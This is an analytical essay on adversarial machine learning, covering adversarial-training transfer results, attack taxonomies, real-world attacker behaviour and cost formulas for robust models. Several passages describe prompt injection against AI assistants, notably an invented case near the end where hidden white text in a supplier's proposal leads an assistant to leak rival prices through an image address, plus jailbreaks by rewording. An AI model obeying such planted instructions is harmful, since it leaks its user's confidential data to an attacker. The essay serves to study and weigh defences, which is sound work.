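Nine dimensions with two categories each allow 512 configurations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of every one for an imaginary email assistant. Nobody is going to build 512 defences, and more dimensions could always be added. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that maintains what it calls the industry's largest taxonomy of injection techniques, announced 18 additions in July alone. If every new trick creates a new category, there will eventually be as many categories as attacks, and the categories will not help anyone.

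The admission rule is a good answer to much of this. A new trick of wording belongs on CrowdStrike's list as soon as someone finds it, but it justifies a new dimension only if defenders would have to respond differently. There are also fewer than 512 configurations to consider for a particular product. If an assistant has no memory, shows users everything it reads and trusts no outside source, three of the nine dimensions are fixed, which leaves 64 configurations, many of which will share a defence.

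The rule doesn't guarantee a short list, however. Chang and colleagues don't claim that their nine dimensions are complete, and they suggest that attacks through images or sound, and attacks that spread between agents, may need additional ones. They also don't specify how much defence coverage must change to count as material. For most of the nine, they argue plausibly that the distinction matters but don't measure its effect. The direct test would be to change one property at a time and see which defences fail, as Zhang and colleagues did for beliefs. Chang and colleagues print examples of attacks altered this way but report success rates only for the variants that combine three properties.

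The distinction is also useful only if people apply it consistently, and some cases are hard to classify. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and planted text tells it to send money to a different account with a note that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. An automated labeller classified the planted instruction as on-topic because both tasks involve a payment. The human label was off-topic because paying the bill and leaking the subscription are different aims. By the same convention, booking a flight and booking a hotel are different topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that each company could draw the line to suit its own product. That would help the company, but buyers could no longer assume that two suppliers mean the same thing when they claim to stop "on-topic" attacks.

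Whether a difference is material also depends on the defences in use. A company that relies on employees to review incoming documents has to treat visible and hidden text as separate categories, because employees can't see the hidden text. If it replaces the employees with a detector that reads everything the agent reads, it can treat the two as one category again.

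## Whether a defence against one attack holds against another

If adversarial attacks form a useful category, a defence that works against some of them should have a good chance of working against the others. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on image classifiers, usually with adversarial training. Image classification is an easy test for the category, because the attacks all alter pictures to produce a wrong label. If protection doesn't carry over between two ways of altering a picture, it is unlikely to carry over from altered pictures to poisoned training data.

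### How adversarial training works

The developer first chooses S, the set of changes to train against. Suppose S allows a change of up to 4/255 in the brightness of each pixel. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and compute the gradient of the model's error for each.
2. Move the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error. If the result falls outside S, move it back to the nearest permitted picture.
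3. Do this several more times, often about ten in all.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that it makes smaller errors on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels.

The attack has to start afresh for each batch, because the adjusted model may no longer fall for the old changes. In symbols, the developer minimises

Σᵢ L( f(A(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

where A(xᵢ) is the altered version of picture xᵢ that the attack finds, yᵢ is the correct label and L is the model's error. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, stress that A only approximates the worst change in S. Training on a weak attack gives no robustness, while a very thorough one would take too long to run on every picture.

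This sum doesn't reward the model for resisting changes outside S, so the model may learn a trick that works only inside S. Tramèr and Boneh found one in a model trained on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Most pixels in these pictures are black (zero), and the model had learned to ignore values below a threshold. Adding at most 0.3 to a black pixel therefore has almost no effect, but changing a few pixels by a large amount can cross the threshold. The model's accuracy was 6.8% when the attacker could choose among three kinds of noise.

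Thresholding also obscured the gradient, which is zero below the threshold. The model therefore looked robust to kinds of noise it had not been trained on, until attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

### Training against two kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to add more kinds of change to S. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture once for each kind of change and trained the model on whichever version gave the higher loss. The changes were noise limited at each pixel (the ∞-norm), noise limited in total across all pixels (the 1-norm), and small rotations and shifts. The table gives the share of pictures that the model labelled correctly after these changes.

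| Attacks in the test | Attacks in training | Average over the two attacks | Attacker picks the more damaging one for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm and 1-norm noise | ∞-norm only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| ∞-norm and 1-norm noise | 1-norm only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| ∞-norm and 1-norm noise | Both | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| ∞-norm noise and rotations | ∞-norm only | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| ∞-norm noise and rotations | Rotations only | 41.3% | 0.0% |
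| ∞-norm noise and rotations | Both | 72.4% | 65.7% |

Training on 1-norm noise protected against ∞-norm noise much better than the reverse. The model trained on 1-norm noise labelled 53.4% of pictures correctly under ∞-norm noise. The model trained on ∞-norm noise labelled 71.0% correctly under that same noise, but only about 19% under 1-norm noise. Training on either noise or rotations gave almost no protection against the other.

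Training on both kinds of noise worked reasonably well. The combined model scored about five percentage points below 66.2%, which was the lower of the two specialised models' scores and the most it could have been expected to reach. Its training also took longer, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), warned that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, although Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

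Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some cases no amount of training would help. In one example, inputs belong to one of two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature nearly always matches the class. Another 10,000 weak features average only 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a lot of random variation, so each is almost useless alone but their sum is reliable. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the averages of the weak features while barely changing the strong one. An attacker who may make changes that add up to 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can hardly affect the sum of the weak ones, which averages 300. A model should therefore rely on the strong feature to resist small shifts everywhere, and on the weak features to resist one large change. The proof shows that, averaged over the two attacks, no model of such data does better than guessing.

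Real pictures are more complicated, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest a milder conflict. Still, the example shows why robustness depends on both the model and the limit on the attack, since a feature that is hard to alter under one limit may be easy to alter under another.

### What two separate scores reveal about a combined attack

Suppose a supplier reports that a model withstands attack A on 70% of inputs and attack B on 60%. An attacker who can use both will succeed on any input where either works. If the 30% of inputs where A succeeds and the 40% where B succeeds don't overlap, the model withstands both attacks on only 30% of inputs. If A succeeds only where B also does, the model withstands both on 60%. The separate scores are compatible with any figure in between.

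Tramèr and Boneh's 1-norm model scored about 66% and 53% against the two kinds of noise, so its combined score could have been anywhere from about 20% to 53%. They measured 53.1%, at the top of that range. For most pictures, their combined models withstood either every kind of change or none, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly. This is modest evidence for a common category, at least for small changes to images.

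The range assumes that the attacker must choose between A and B. If the attacker can mix them, the model may misclassify pictures that it classifies correctly under either attack alone, and the score may fall below 30%. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for their best CIFAR-10 model and from 83.8% to 62.6% for their digit model. Mixing the two kinds of noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

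### Attacks that nobody trained on

A defender can train a model only on attacks he has thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models against eight attacks at various strengths, using 100 classes of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They measured how well models trained on ∞-norm or 2-norm noise resisted six other attacks, including artificial fog, artificial snow and warping of the image. Their score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so a score of 100 means the model did about as well as one trained specifically against it.

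An undefended model averaged 14.0 on the six attacks, and the best model trained on 2-norm noise averaged 50.7. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems slightly harsh, because training on one kind of noise closed over 40% of the gap between no defence and a purpose-built one, and it helped substantially against snow and warping, which look nothing like noise. The training did not bring a similar gain against fog, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.7% to 76.8%.

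Training against stronger noise of one kind could weaken a model's defence against other attacks. When the strength of ∞-norm noise in training rose from 4 to 32, the score against ∞-norm attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average against the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with ∞-norm noise would have chosen the stronger training and believed it made the model safer. Training on both kinds of noise together took twice the computing power and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

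In a separate comparison, AugMix, which mixes random alterations into the training pictures and uses no attacks, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2. This gain was smaller than that from adversarial training, but accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose slightly. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen*, added eighteen new attacks to the test and were more optimistic, reporting many techniques that improve robustness to attacks outside the training set.

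An average over attacks also depends on the mix. If a defence fails on 2% of attacks of type X and 40% of type Y, a test with 95% X reports a failure rate of

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

and a test with equal numbers reports 21%. An attacker who discovers the difference will use only Y and succeed 40% of the time. A supplier could therefore advertise, quite truthfully, that its product stops 96% of adversarial attacks, while a buyer who faces mostly type Y would be badly protected. The broader the category, the more room there is for a convenient mix.

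### Results since 2023

Later work has found the same problem as the experiments by Tramèr and Boneh and by Kang and colleagues. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended image models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. The models' average performance had improved, but they did worse than random guessing against an attacker who could pick the worst of these attacks. A model can do worse than random guessing because an attacker can search for inputs that fool it but can't influence a random guess. The result presumably depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since almost any model fails if the attacker may alter a picture enough.

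Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. His paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so this figure deserves more caution than the peer-reviewed benchmark.

The most encouraging recent result for images comes from a 2025 study by Dai and colleagues. They retrained models as new attacks appeared, and penalised large changes in the scores that a model computes before it chooses a label. Across more than 100 combinations of attacks, the models learned to resist newer attacks while keeping their robustness to older ones. A defender who can update a model may therefore be able to add protection against new attacks without losing it against old ones. But the models had to be trained on each new attack first, and Talluri notes that the method offers no guarantee against types of attack outside the training.

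Language models show a similar pattern. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which people got past the safeguards of most leading models at the time by rewording forbidden requests politely or in the past tense. The models' training to refuse harmful requests had evidently not carried over to small changes in wording. Newer training methods do better. For example, GPT-5.6 held up in scenarios outside its training set, though the test used the same automated attacker it had trained with.

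Schwinn and colleagues also report strong results from classifiers that inspect a language model's inputs and outputs. An output filter can recognise instructions for a bomb however the user obtained them, so its coverage depends much more on the harm it looks for than on the form of the attack. A user can still split the request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers, and the filter would not stop an assistant from emailing a file to the wrong person. Still, a developer who wants one defence to cover many attacks is probably best off looking for the harmful outcome they share.

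### Whether one list of attacks will do for every test

Perhaps defences need to differ but testers can use the same attacks everywhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) examined this by splitting eight well-known attacks into parts, such as the formula for the model's error and the rule for taking the next step, and recombining them. They ran the resulting 576 attacks, 568 of them new, on seven datasets covering phishing sites, network intrusions, malware and images.

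The researchers judged each attack by how far the model's accuracy fell as the permitted change grew, and in some tests they also counted computing time against the attack. No attack was best at every size of change. The rankings stayed fairly similar when they varied the weight given to computing time but kept the same norm for measuring the change, but not when they switched norms.

The type of data mattered too. With ∞-norm attacks, the ranking for handwritten digits held almost perfectly for pictures of clothing, and the ranking for one network-intrusion dataset held for another. No other dataset's ranking predicted the CIFAR-10 ranking well. Attacks on similar tasks therefore have something in common, which supports using categories, but much narrower ones than "adversarial attack".

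Defending the model also changed how the attacks ranked. For one threat model on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. A tester who reused the attacks that worked best on an undefended model to test a defended version would overestimate its robustness, whatever the defence.

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks, not defences, so their work isn't direct evidence that a defence against one attack fails against another. They also changed the numbers that describe a program or network connection without checking that the altered program or connection would still work. Their malware and intrusion results are therefore more informative about classifiers than about what a criminal could send.

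### When one protection weakens another

A defence against one attack can make another attack easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in 2019 that adversarial training made image classifiers more vulnerable to membership inference.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiment suggests a reason. Their CIFAR-10 models trained on two kinds of change labelled every training picture correctly, but the one trained on both kinds of noise labelled only 61.1% of new pictures correctly under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that such models were memorising more. Suppose that model also labels every training picture correctly under attack, as their discussion implies. An outsider who has a labelled picture and can run the attack could then guess that the picture was in the training data whenever the model still labels it correctly under attack. With equal numbers of training pictures and new ones, the outsider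 would be right about all the training pictures and 38.9% of the new ones, or about 69% overall. The undefended model labelled 95.7% of new pictures correctly without an attack, so guessing in the same way from its ordinary labels would be right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The harm from someone identifying a training example depends on the data. A company that trained on public photographs of traffic signs is not harmed, but a hospital that trained on patients' scans might be.

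Szyller and Asokan found that several methods for proving who owns a model or its training data, such as hidden watermarks, interfere with adversarial training or with training that limits how much any one record can influence the model. In a later survey with Duddu, they covered interactions among defences more widely and proposed that overfitting and memorisation explain many of them. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that trying to make a trained language model forget particular material, known as unlearning, can increase the leakage of private data.

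These conflicts are a fairly good argument for keeping a broad heading. Someone who works only on evasion may never measure membership inference, and so would miss the damage that a successful defence does elsewhere. They are more likely to check for it if they work from a list of every attack family. They can't tell from the list how two protections will interact, because that depends on the particular pair and on which losses the defender cares about. The broad heading does harm if it leads a developer to treat "robustness to adversarial attacks" as one quantity to increase.

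### Problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues think another decade of work on adversarial machine learning may fail to produce meaningful progress, because the problems that researchers study in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones. This is a more careful claim than the title of the 2026 version of their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

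Researchers could agree on what counted as an error by an image classifier, but for a jailbreak they must decide whether an answer is harmful, and non-experts can't reliably tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, it can get a near-perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

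It has even become hard to tell what was in a model's training data. A model may be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* because it was trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so an accurate summary doesn't show that the book itself was in the training data. Researchers used to check whether a record was included by training a second model without it, which is impractical when one training run costs millions of dollars.

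Rando and colleagues claim that people find better attacks than automated search does. That claim is weaker now that Kurakin and colleagues' team of AI agents has broken models on which people's attacks rarely worked. But Rando and colleagues' warning about averages still holds. Though they accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, they point out that such models may still fail against the worst attack. The calculation with types X and Y shows how much a model's average resistance can differ from its resistance to the worst attack.

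Rando and colleagues compare six research areas on seven difficulties, which unintentionally tests whether the areas belong in one category. Jailbreaks and prompt injections have the same six difficulties, and poisoning has all seven. Membership inference has only three: defining success, separating one piece of data from another, and reproducing results. Defining success is the only difficulty that all six areas share, and even that is doubtful, because they write elsewhere that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. One can check, for example, whether an assistant sent an email to the attacker. The areas have enough in common for one paper to discuss them together, but a solution to one would leave much of the work in the others undone.

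Schwinn and colleagues respond to the same worries by proposing smaller problems. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which software can detect without a judge, rather than whether the model produces anything harmful. They also propose scoring each type of harm separately, because a total score can mix weakness under attack with a developer's decision about what to allow. For example, some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though certain models would reproduce it for anyone who asked.

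Their most inventive suggestion is to test attacks on a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the user types a particular hidden phrase. The researcher knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find one must be at fault. Researchers working on image models could run a similar check by removing all limits on the attacker, who should then always succeed. That check doesn't work well on language models, because automated attacks often fail even without limits.

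Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objection that progress on such problems may not transfer to real systems, citing defences against small pixel changes that failed against changes of colour or weather. The objection is serious because, in image classifiers, robustness to one norm carries over unevenly to another. Similarly, a model that never reveals its key may still reveal a customer's file. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope with the broader ones. That is probably true, but solving the limited problems wouldn't necessarily solve the broader ones.

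The proposal is better suited to improving attacks, which is mostly why Schwinn and colleagues want the hidden key. A more efficient search for inputs could be useful whether the goal is a slur, a key or an email to a stranger, which is a reason for people who build search methods to share a common category. There is reason not to use that category to report how secure a product is, because both papers trace much of the confusion to vague goals, and Schwinn and colleagues specifically blame scores that combine different goals. Researchers would also need to test the search methods on each kind of target, because Sheatsley and colleagues found that an attack's rank on one model can be a poor guide to its rank on another.

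## What real attackers do, and when a robust model is worth its cost

Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction. Researchers have designed stickers that make a vision model misread a stop sign, but this takes expertise and effort, and the stickers may not fool the model in a real car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over. He could also put a bag over it. Neither method requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle.

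Wind can blow over a road sign, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car therefore needs to stay safe when its model misses or misreads a sign, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A classifier that resisted subtle adversarial stickers but misread ordinary signs more often might not make the car safer.

The examples of the altered number plate and the altered cheque have the same weakness, which is that the attacker doesn't need to fool a model. Even a driver who wants his plate to look normal, in case the police stop him for something else, could use a retractable cover. Cheque forgers already make money without fooling a model.

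An attacker weighs fooling the model against every other way of getting what he wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that researchers tend to leave out the other ways. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also notes that adversarial examples are not the attacker's only method, and that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems.

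### Evidence from phishing, spam and network intrusion

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

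Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have used for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 evasive pages from this data. Attackers had, for example, blurred a company's logo or added a background pattern.

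This is good evidence that simple tricks work against modern detectors. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who used gradients well would aim for a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, and such a page might never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

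A phishing page that gets past the detector must also fool a person. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people, who each judged 15 screenshots of web pages. Everyone saw some legitimate pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, while the other half saw some of the real evasive pages and phishing pages that the researchers had altered to beat their own detector. Three of the four kinds of alteration, such as a new background image, fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People spotted the phishing more often when the alteration was random typing errors.

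People also spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the attackers may have lost some victims in exchange for getting past the detector. The participants knew the study was about phishing and were probably more alert than at home, but this applied to both groups.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, in which the first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of test queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer would struggle to infer any single model's output.

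Most research judges an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A criminal might well prefer the second team's approach if queries are cheap and time is short. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

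*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and nobody designs these systems to answer outsiders' queries. Attackers need neither gradients nor query responses to make blind changes to network traffic, which are trivially easy to make. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its account of what real attackers have done, so it doesn't independently confirm theirs.

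### What practitioners report

Companies have mostly not prepared for these attacks. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews that Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues held at small companies. Some practitioners took attacks on machine learning seriously, while others had not heard of them or were not concerned. Participants often confused these attacks with ordinary security threats, so it is hard to know what someone means when they say they have never seen an adversarial attack.

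Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The sample is far too small to show how common such problems are, and a vulnerability may never have been attacked. Some of the problems participants mentioned, such as indirect access to private data and devices that outsiders could reverse-engineer, only loosely fit even the broad use of "adversarial attack".

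Participants with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, but those with a background in machine learning did not. This might mean that machine-learning engineers overlook a real danger, or that security specialists worry more in general. Of the eight participants who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the best description of how someone might attack one.

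### The case against robust models for most companies

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. An attacker who had to alter a lot of data could usually achieve more by putting the effort elsewhere. They argue that most companies don't need a robust model (one that an adversary can't easily subvert), because attacks are unlikely or something other than machine learning would deal with them better.

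Raff and colleagues regard theft of training data through a model's answers as solvable. A company can use differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the answers reveal little about any single record. They call evasion realistic unless it requires complete knowledge of the model, because an attacker with that knowledge has probably already broken into the company and has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a patient's scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record. They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on counts of attacks.

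Many of the recommended measures are cheap. Against evasion, a company can ask for a credit card before giving access, add handwritten rules, or retrain the model every quarter so that attacks on the old version become less effective. Against poisoning, it can digitally sign each training record and its label, which would expose any later tampering. A signature wouldn't reveal that a record was already bad when it arrived, but the company could still return to an earlier version of the data.

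Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight documented cases, most of them from a public list of attacks that the research organisation MITRE maintains. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax system's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key. A face-recognition model that resisted small changes to pictures would presumably still have accepted the deepfakes.

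In another case, an antivirus product from Cylance used a whitelist to avoid blocking harmless programs. Outsiders could work out what was on the list and insert text from it into malware, which the product then judged harmless. Here Raff and colleagues do think a robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. They add that researchers had described the same trick in 2005, as the "good word" attack on spam filters. This supports a category that covers both spam and malware, since the developers might have anticipated the attack if they had known the older work.

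Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly when a data theft has exposed the model or when the company ships it to users who can take it apart. They also single out governments, banks, and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. They still recommend that everyone else plan for robustness in the long term, because they expect that as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

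Their argument is weaker because they left out cases that relied on human effort alone. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages after some of them taught it to. This was a successful poisoning attack in the broad sense of "adversarial attack", so poisoning looks unrealistic partly because of how they chose their cases. Even so, their remedy for Tay was for people to review new data and new model versions before release, which fits their view that a robust model is often unnecessary.

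The assumption that attackers must break in to gain complete knowledge of a model is also weak. If a company builds its product on a published model, attackers have much of that knowledge from the start.

### The break-even share of attacked inputs

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so its value depends on how many inputs are attacks. Let p be that share. Suppose the robust model is z percentage points less accurate than the normal one on ordinary inputs and g points more accurate on attacked inputs. Choosing the robust model changes overall accuracy by

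p × g − (1 − p) × z

This is zero when

p* = z / (z + g)

If attackers account for more than p* of the inputs, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall. For a model that loses 8 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 60 on attackers' inputs, p* is 8/68, or 11.8%.

Raff and colleagues use a special case of this formula. They assume that the normal model fails on every attacked input and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If A is the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, then z + g = A and the break-even share is z/A. In their example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

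These assumptions are about as favourable to the robust model as they could be, so z/A is the minimum share of inputs that must be attacks before that model makes fewer mistakes than the standard one. When Kang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model against 2-norm noise in 2019, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Even if it had resisted every attack on pictures it would otherwise have labelled correctly, it would have made fewer mistakes than the standard model only if more than 11.4% of the pictures were attacks.

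Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three models by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. A defence called ALP beats the undefended model only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs, because it gains about 13 points under attack for each point it loses otherwise. The 7.1% figure assumes an attacker who searches for a pixel change in ten steps. If a better search found more of ALP's mistakes, ALP would gain less under attack and the threshold would rise.

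The third model, M-PGD, was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than ALP on ordinary pictures and more robust than the undefended model. When attacks were a small share of inputs, the undefended model made fewer mistakes than M-PGD, and when they were a larger share, ALP did.

### Unequal costs and the price of training

Not every mistake costs the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may repay voluntarily, or a court may make him, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If cₙ is the cost of an ordinary mistake and cₐ the cost of one that an attacker causes, the break-even share becomes

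p* = cₙz / (cₙz + cₐg)

| Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs | Accuracy gained on attacked inputs | Cost of an attacker-caused mistake, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 60 points | The same | 11.8% |
| 8 points | 20 points | The same | 28.6% |
| 8 points | 60 points | 10 times as much | 1.3% |
| 8 points | 60 points | 100 times as much | 0.13% |
| 8 points | 60 points | One fifth as much | 40% |

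The lender's case may be near the fourth row. A spam filter's is closer to the last row, because letting through an unwanted advertisement does less harm than blocking a job offer. Two companies could therefore be right to make opposite decisions about the same model.

The extra training cost also matters. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing power to train. That seems high for adversarial training with about ten attack steps per batch, which should take roughly ten times as much for a model of the same size. Whether the model recovers this cost depends on how much it is used. If 15% of inputs are attacks, and the model loses 8 points of accuracy on clean inputs but gains 60 on attacks, it avoids 2.2 mistakes per 100 inputs. At $1 a mistake, it would recover an extra $1 million in training costs after about 45 million inputs.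 A large mail provider might reach that volume quickly, but a small firm might never reach it.

### Which attacks to count

To use the formula, a company has to estimate p. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. But the experts can count only the attacks they recognise, and p could rise sharply the following week.

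The gain g is measured on particular attacks, so the company should count only attacks of that kind in p. Suppose that 15% of its inputs are adversarial attacks in the broad sense, but only a tenth of those are the small pixel changes that its robust model resists. If the company sets p to 15%, it will expect to gain 2.2 points of accuracy. If the robust model does no better than the normal one against the other attacks, it actually gains 0.9 points on the pixel changes and loses 6.8 on ordinary inputs. Using the broad category would then lead the company to buy a defence that lowers its accuracy by 5.9 points.

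The value of p also changes after the company installs the defence, because some attackers will give up and others will switch to attacks it doesn't cover. For example, someone who can't fool a car by putting stickers on a road sign can still knock the sign over. A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder or more expensive. Gilmer and colleagues note that imperfect malware detectors may be useful when they rely on features that are hard or expensive to alter, or when attackers have little incentive to evade them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

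### Missing reports and new incentives

The lack of recorded attacks may be misleading. A fooled detector raises no alarm, and a company that notices an attack may keep quiet about it. There may also have been few targets worth attacking. Until recently, fooling a model usually produced only a wrong label, but someone who fools an AI assistant may be able to obtain a company's files or send messages in an employee's name.

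Prompt injection can also take little effort. The attacker doesn't need to design a sticker or know anything about gradients, because a sentence in an email may be enough, and he can send the same email to thousands of people. For someone who wants to steal files from an office, attacking the model this way may be easier than breaking in.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support this. Security researchers found EchoLeak and the flaw in Copilot's memory, and Microsoft fixed both. These cases show what an attacker could have done, but not that criminals did it. Better evidence of intent comes from the phishing emails that Barracuda found and the malware that Check Point reported, which contained a message to AI systems that analyse malware.

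These cases show that some real attackers target language models, but not how many do or how often they succeed. The malware's message was a plain request, which fits the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers prefer simple tactics. A company that dismissed all adversarial attacks because nobody seems to compute gradients would be misreading their work.

If an injected instruction could do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, a robust model that loses 8 points on ordinary inputs and gains 60 on attacks is worth having even when only one input in 750 is an attack. If the company first cuts the assistant's access, so that an attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the break-even share rises back to 11.8%. This suggests that a company should restrict access first, because doing so reduces both the harm from an attack and the need to accept a less capable model.

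Most companies that use assistants buy the model ready-made. The developer pays for the robust training and can spread the cost over all its customers, so it may have good reason to build a robust model even if no single customer could justify building one. If the robust version does ordinary work as well and costs the same, a customer should choose it however rare attacks are.

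## Taxonomies that sort attacks by goal, access and technique

Suppose a supplier shares a proposal with a customer's purchasing manager. The proposal contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant that reads it to look up the prices rival suppliers have quoted and put them into the address of an image on the supplier's server. When the manager asks her assistant for a summary, it searches her files, writes the summary and loads the image. Loading the image sends the prices to the supplier.

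This incident is invented, but it works much like EchoLeak, with a document instead of an email. It is a good test of taxonomies that cover all adversarial attacks and sort them by their properties. The five action spaces describe only what an attacker may send, and the nine dimensions cover only prompt injection. The broader schemes also record the attacker's goals, access and methods. A security team that used one to classify the incident should learn something about what to do next.

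### What the attacker influences and what he breaks

Barreno and colleagues proposed an early scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). The scheme has three axes, which a spam filter can illustrate.

| Axis | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes what the model learns | He sends junk full of everyday words, so that a filter trained on it starts to treat those words as signs of spam |
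| Influence | Exploratory: the attacker exploits a model that has already learned | He rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through |
| Specificity | Targeted | He wants to keep one rival's bid from reaching one customer |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | He wants any of his advertisements to reach anyone |
| Security violation | Integrity: something hostile passes as harmless | A scam lands in the inbox |
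| Security violation | Availability: errors make the system unusable | The filter junks so much real mail that people turn it off |

Several of the same researchers later added privacy as a third kind of violation. For example, a sender could use the filter's answers to work out which messages it was trained on.

"Targeted" here means that the attacker cares about particular messages or people, rather than needing a particular wrong label, so two specialists using different definitions can disagree about whether an attack is targeted and both be right.

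The influence axis helps most with choosing a defence. A provider can stop some causative attacks by checking mail before training on it, but this won't catch an advertisement that someone rewords after training. The type of violation matters too. A stricter filter is a natural response to spam that gets through, but it would help an attacker who wants real mail sent to the junk folder.

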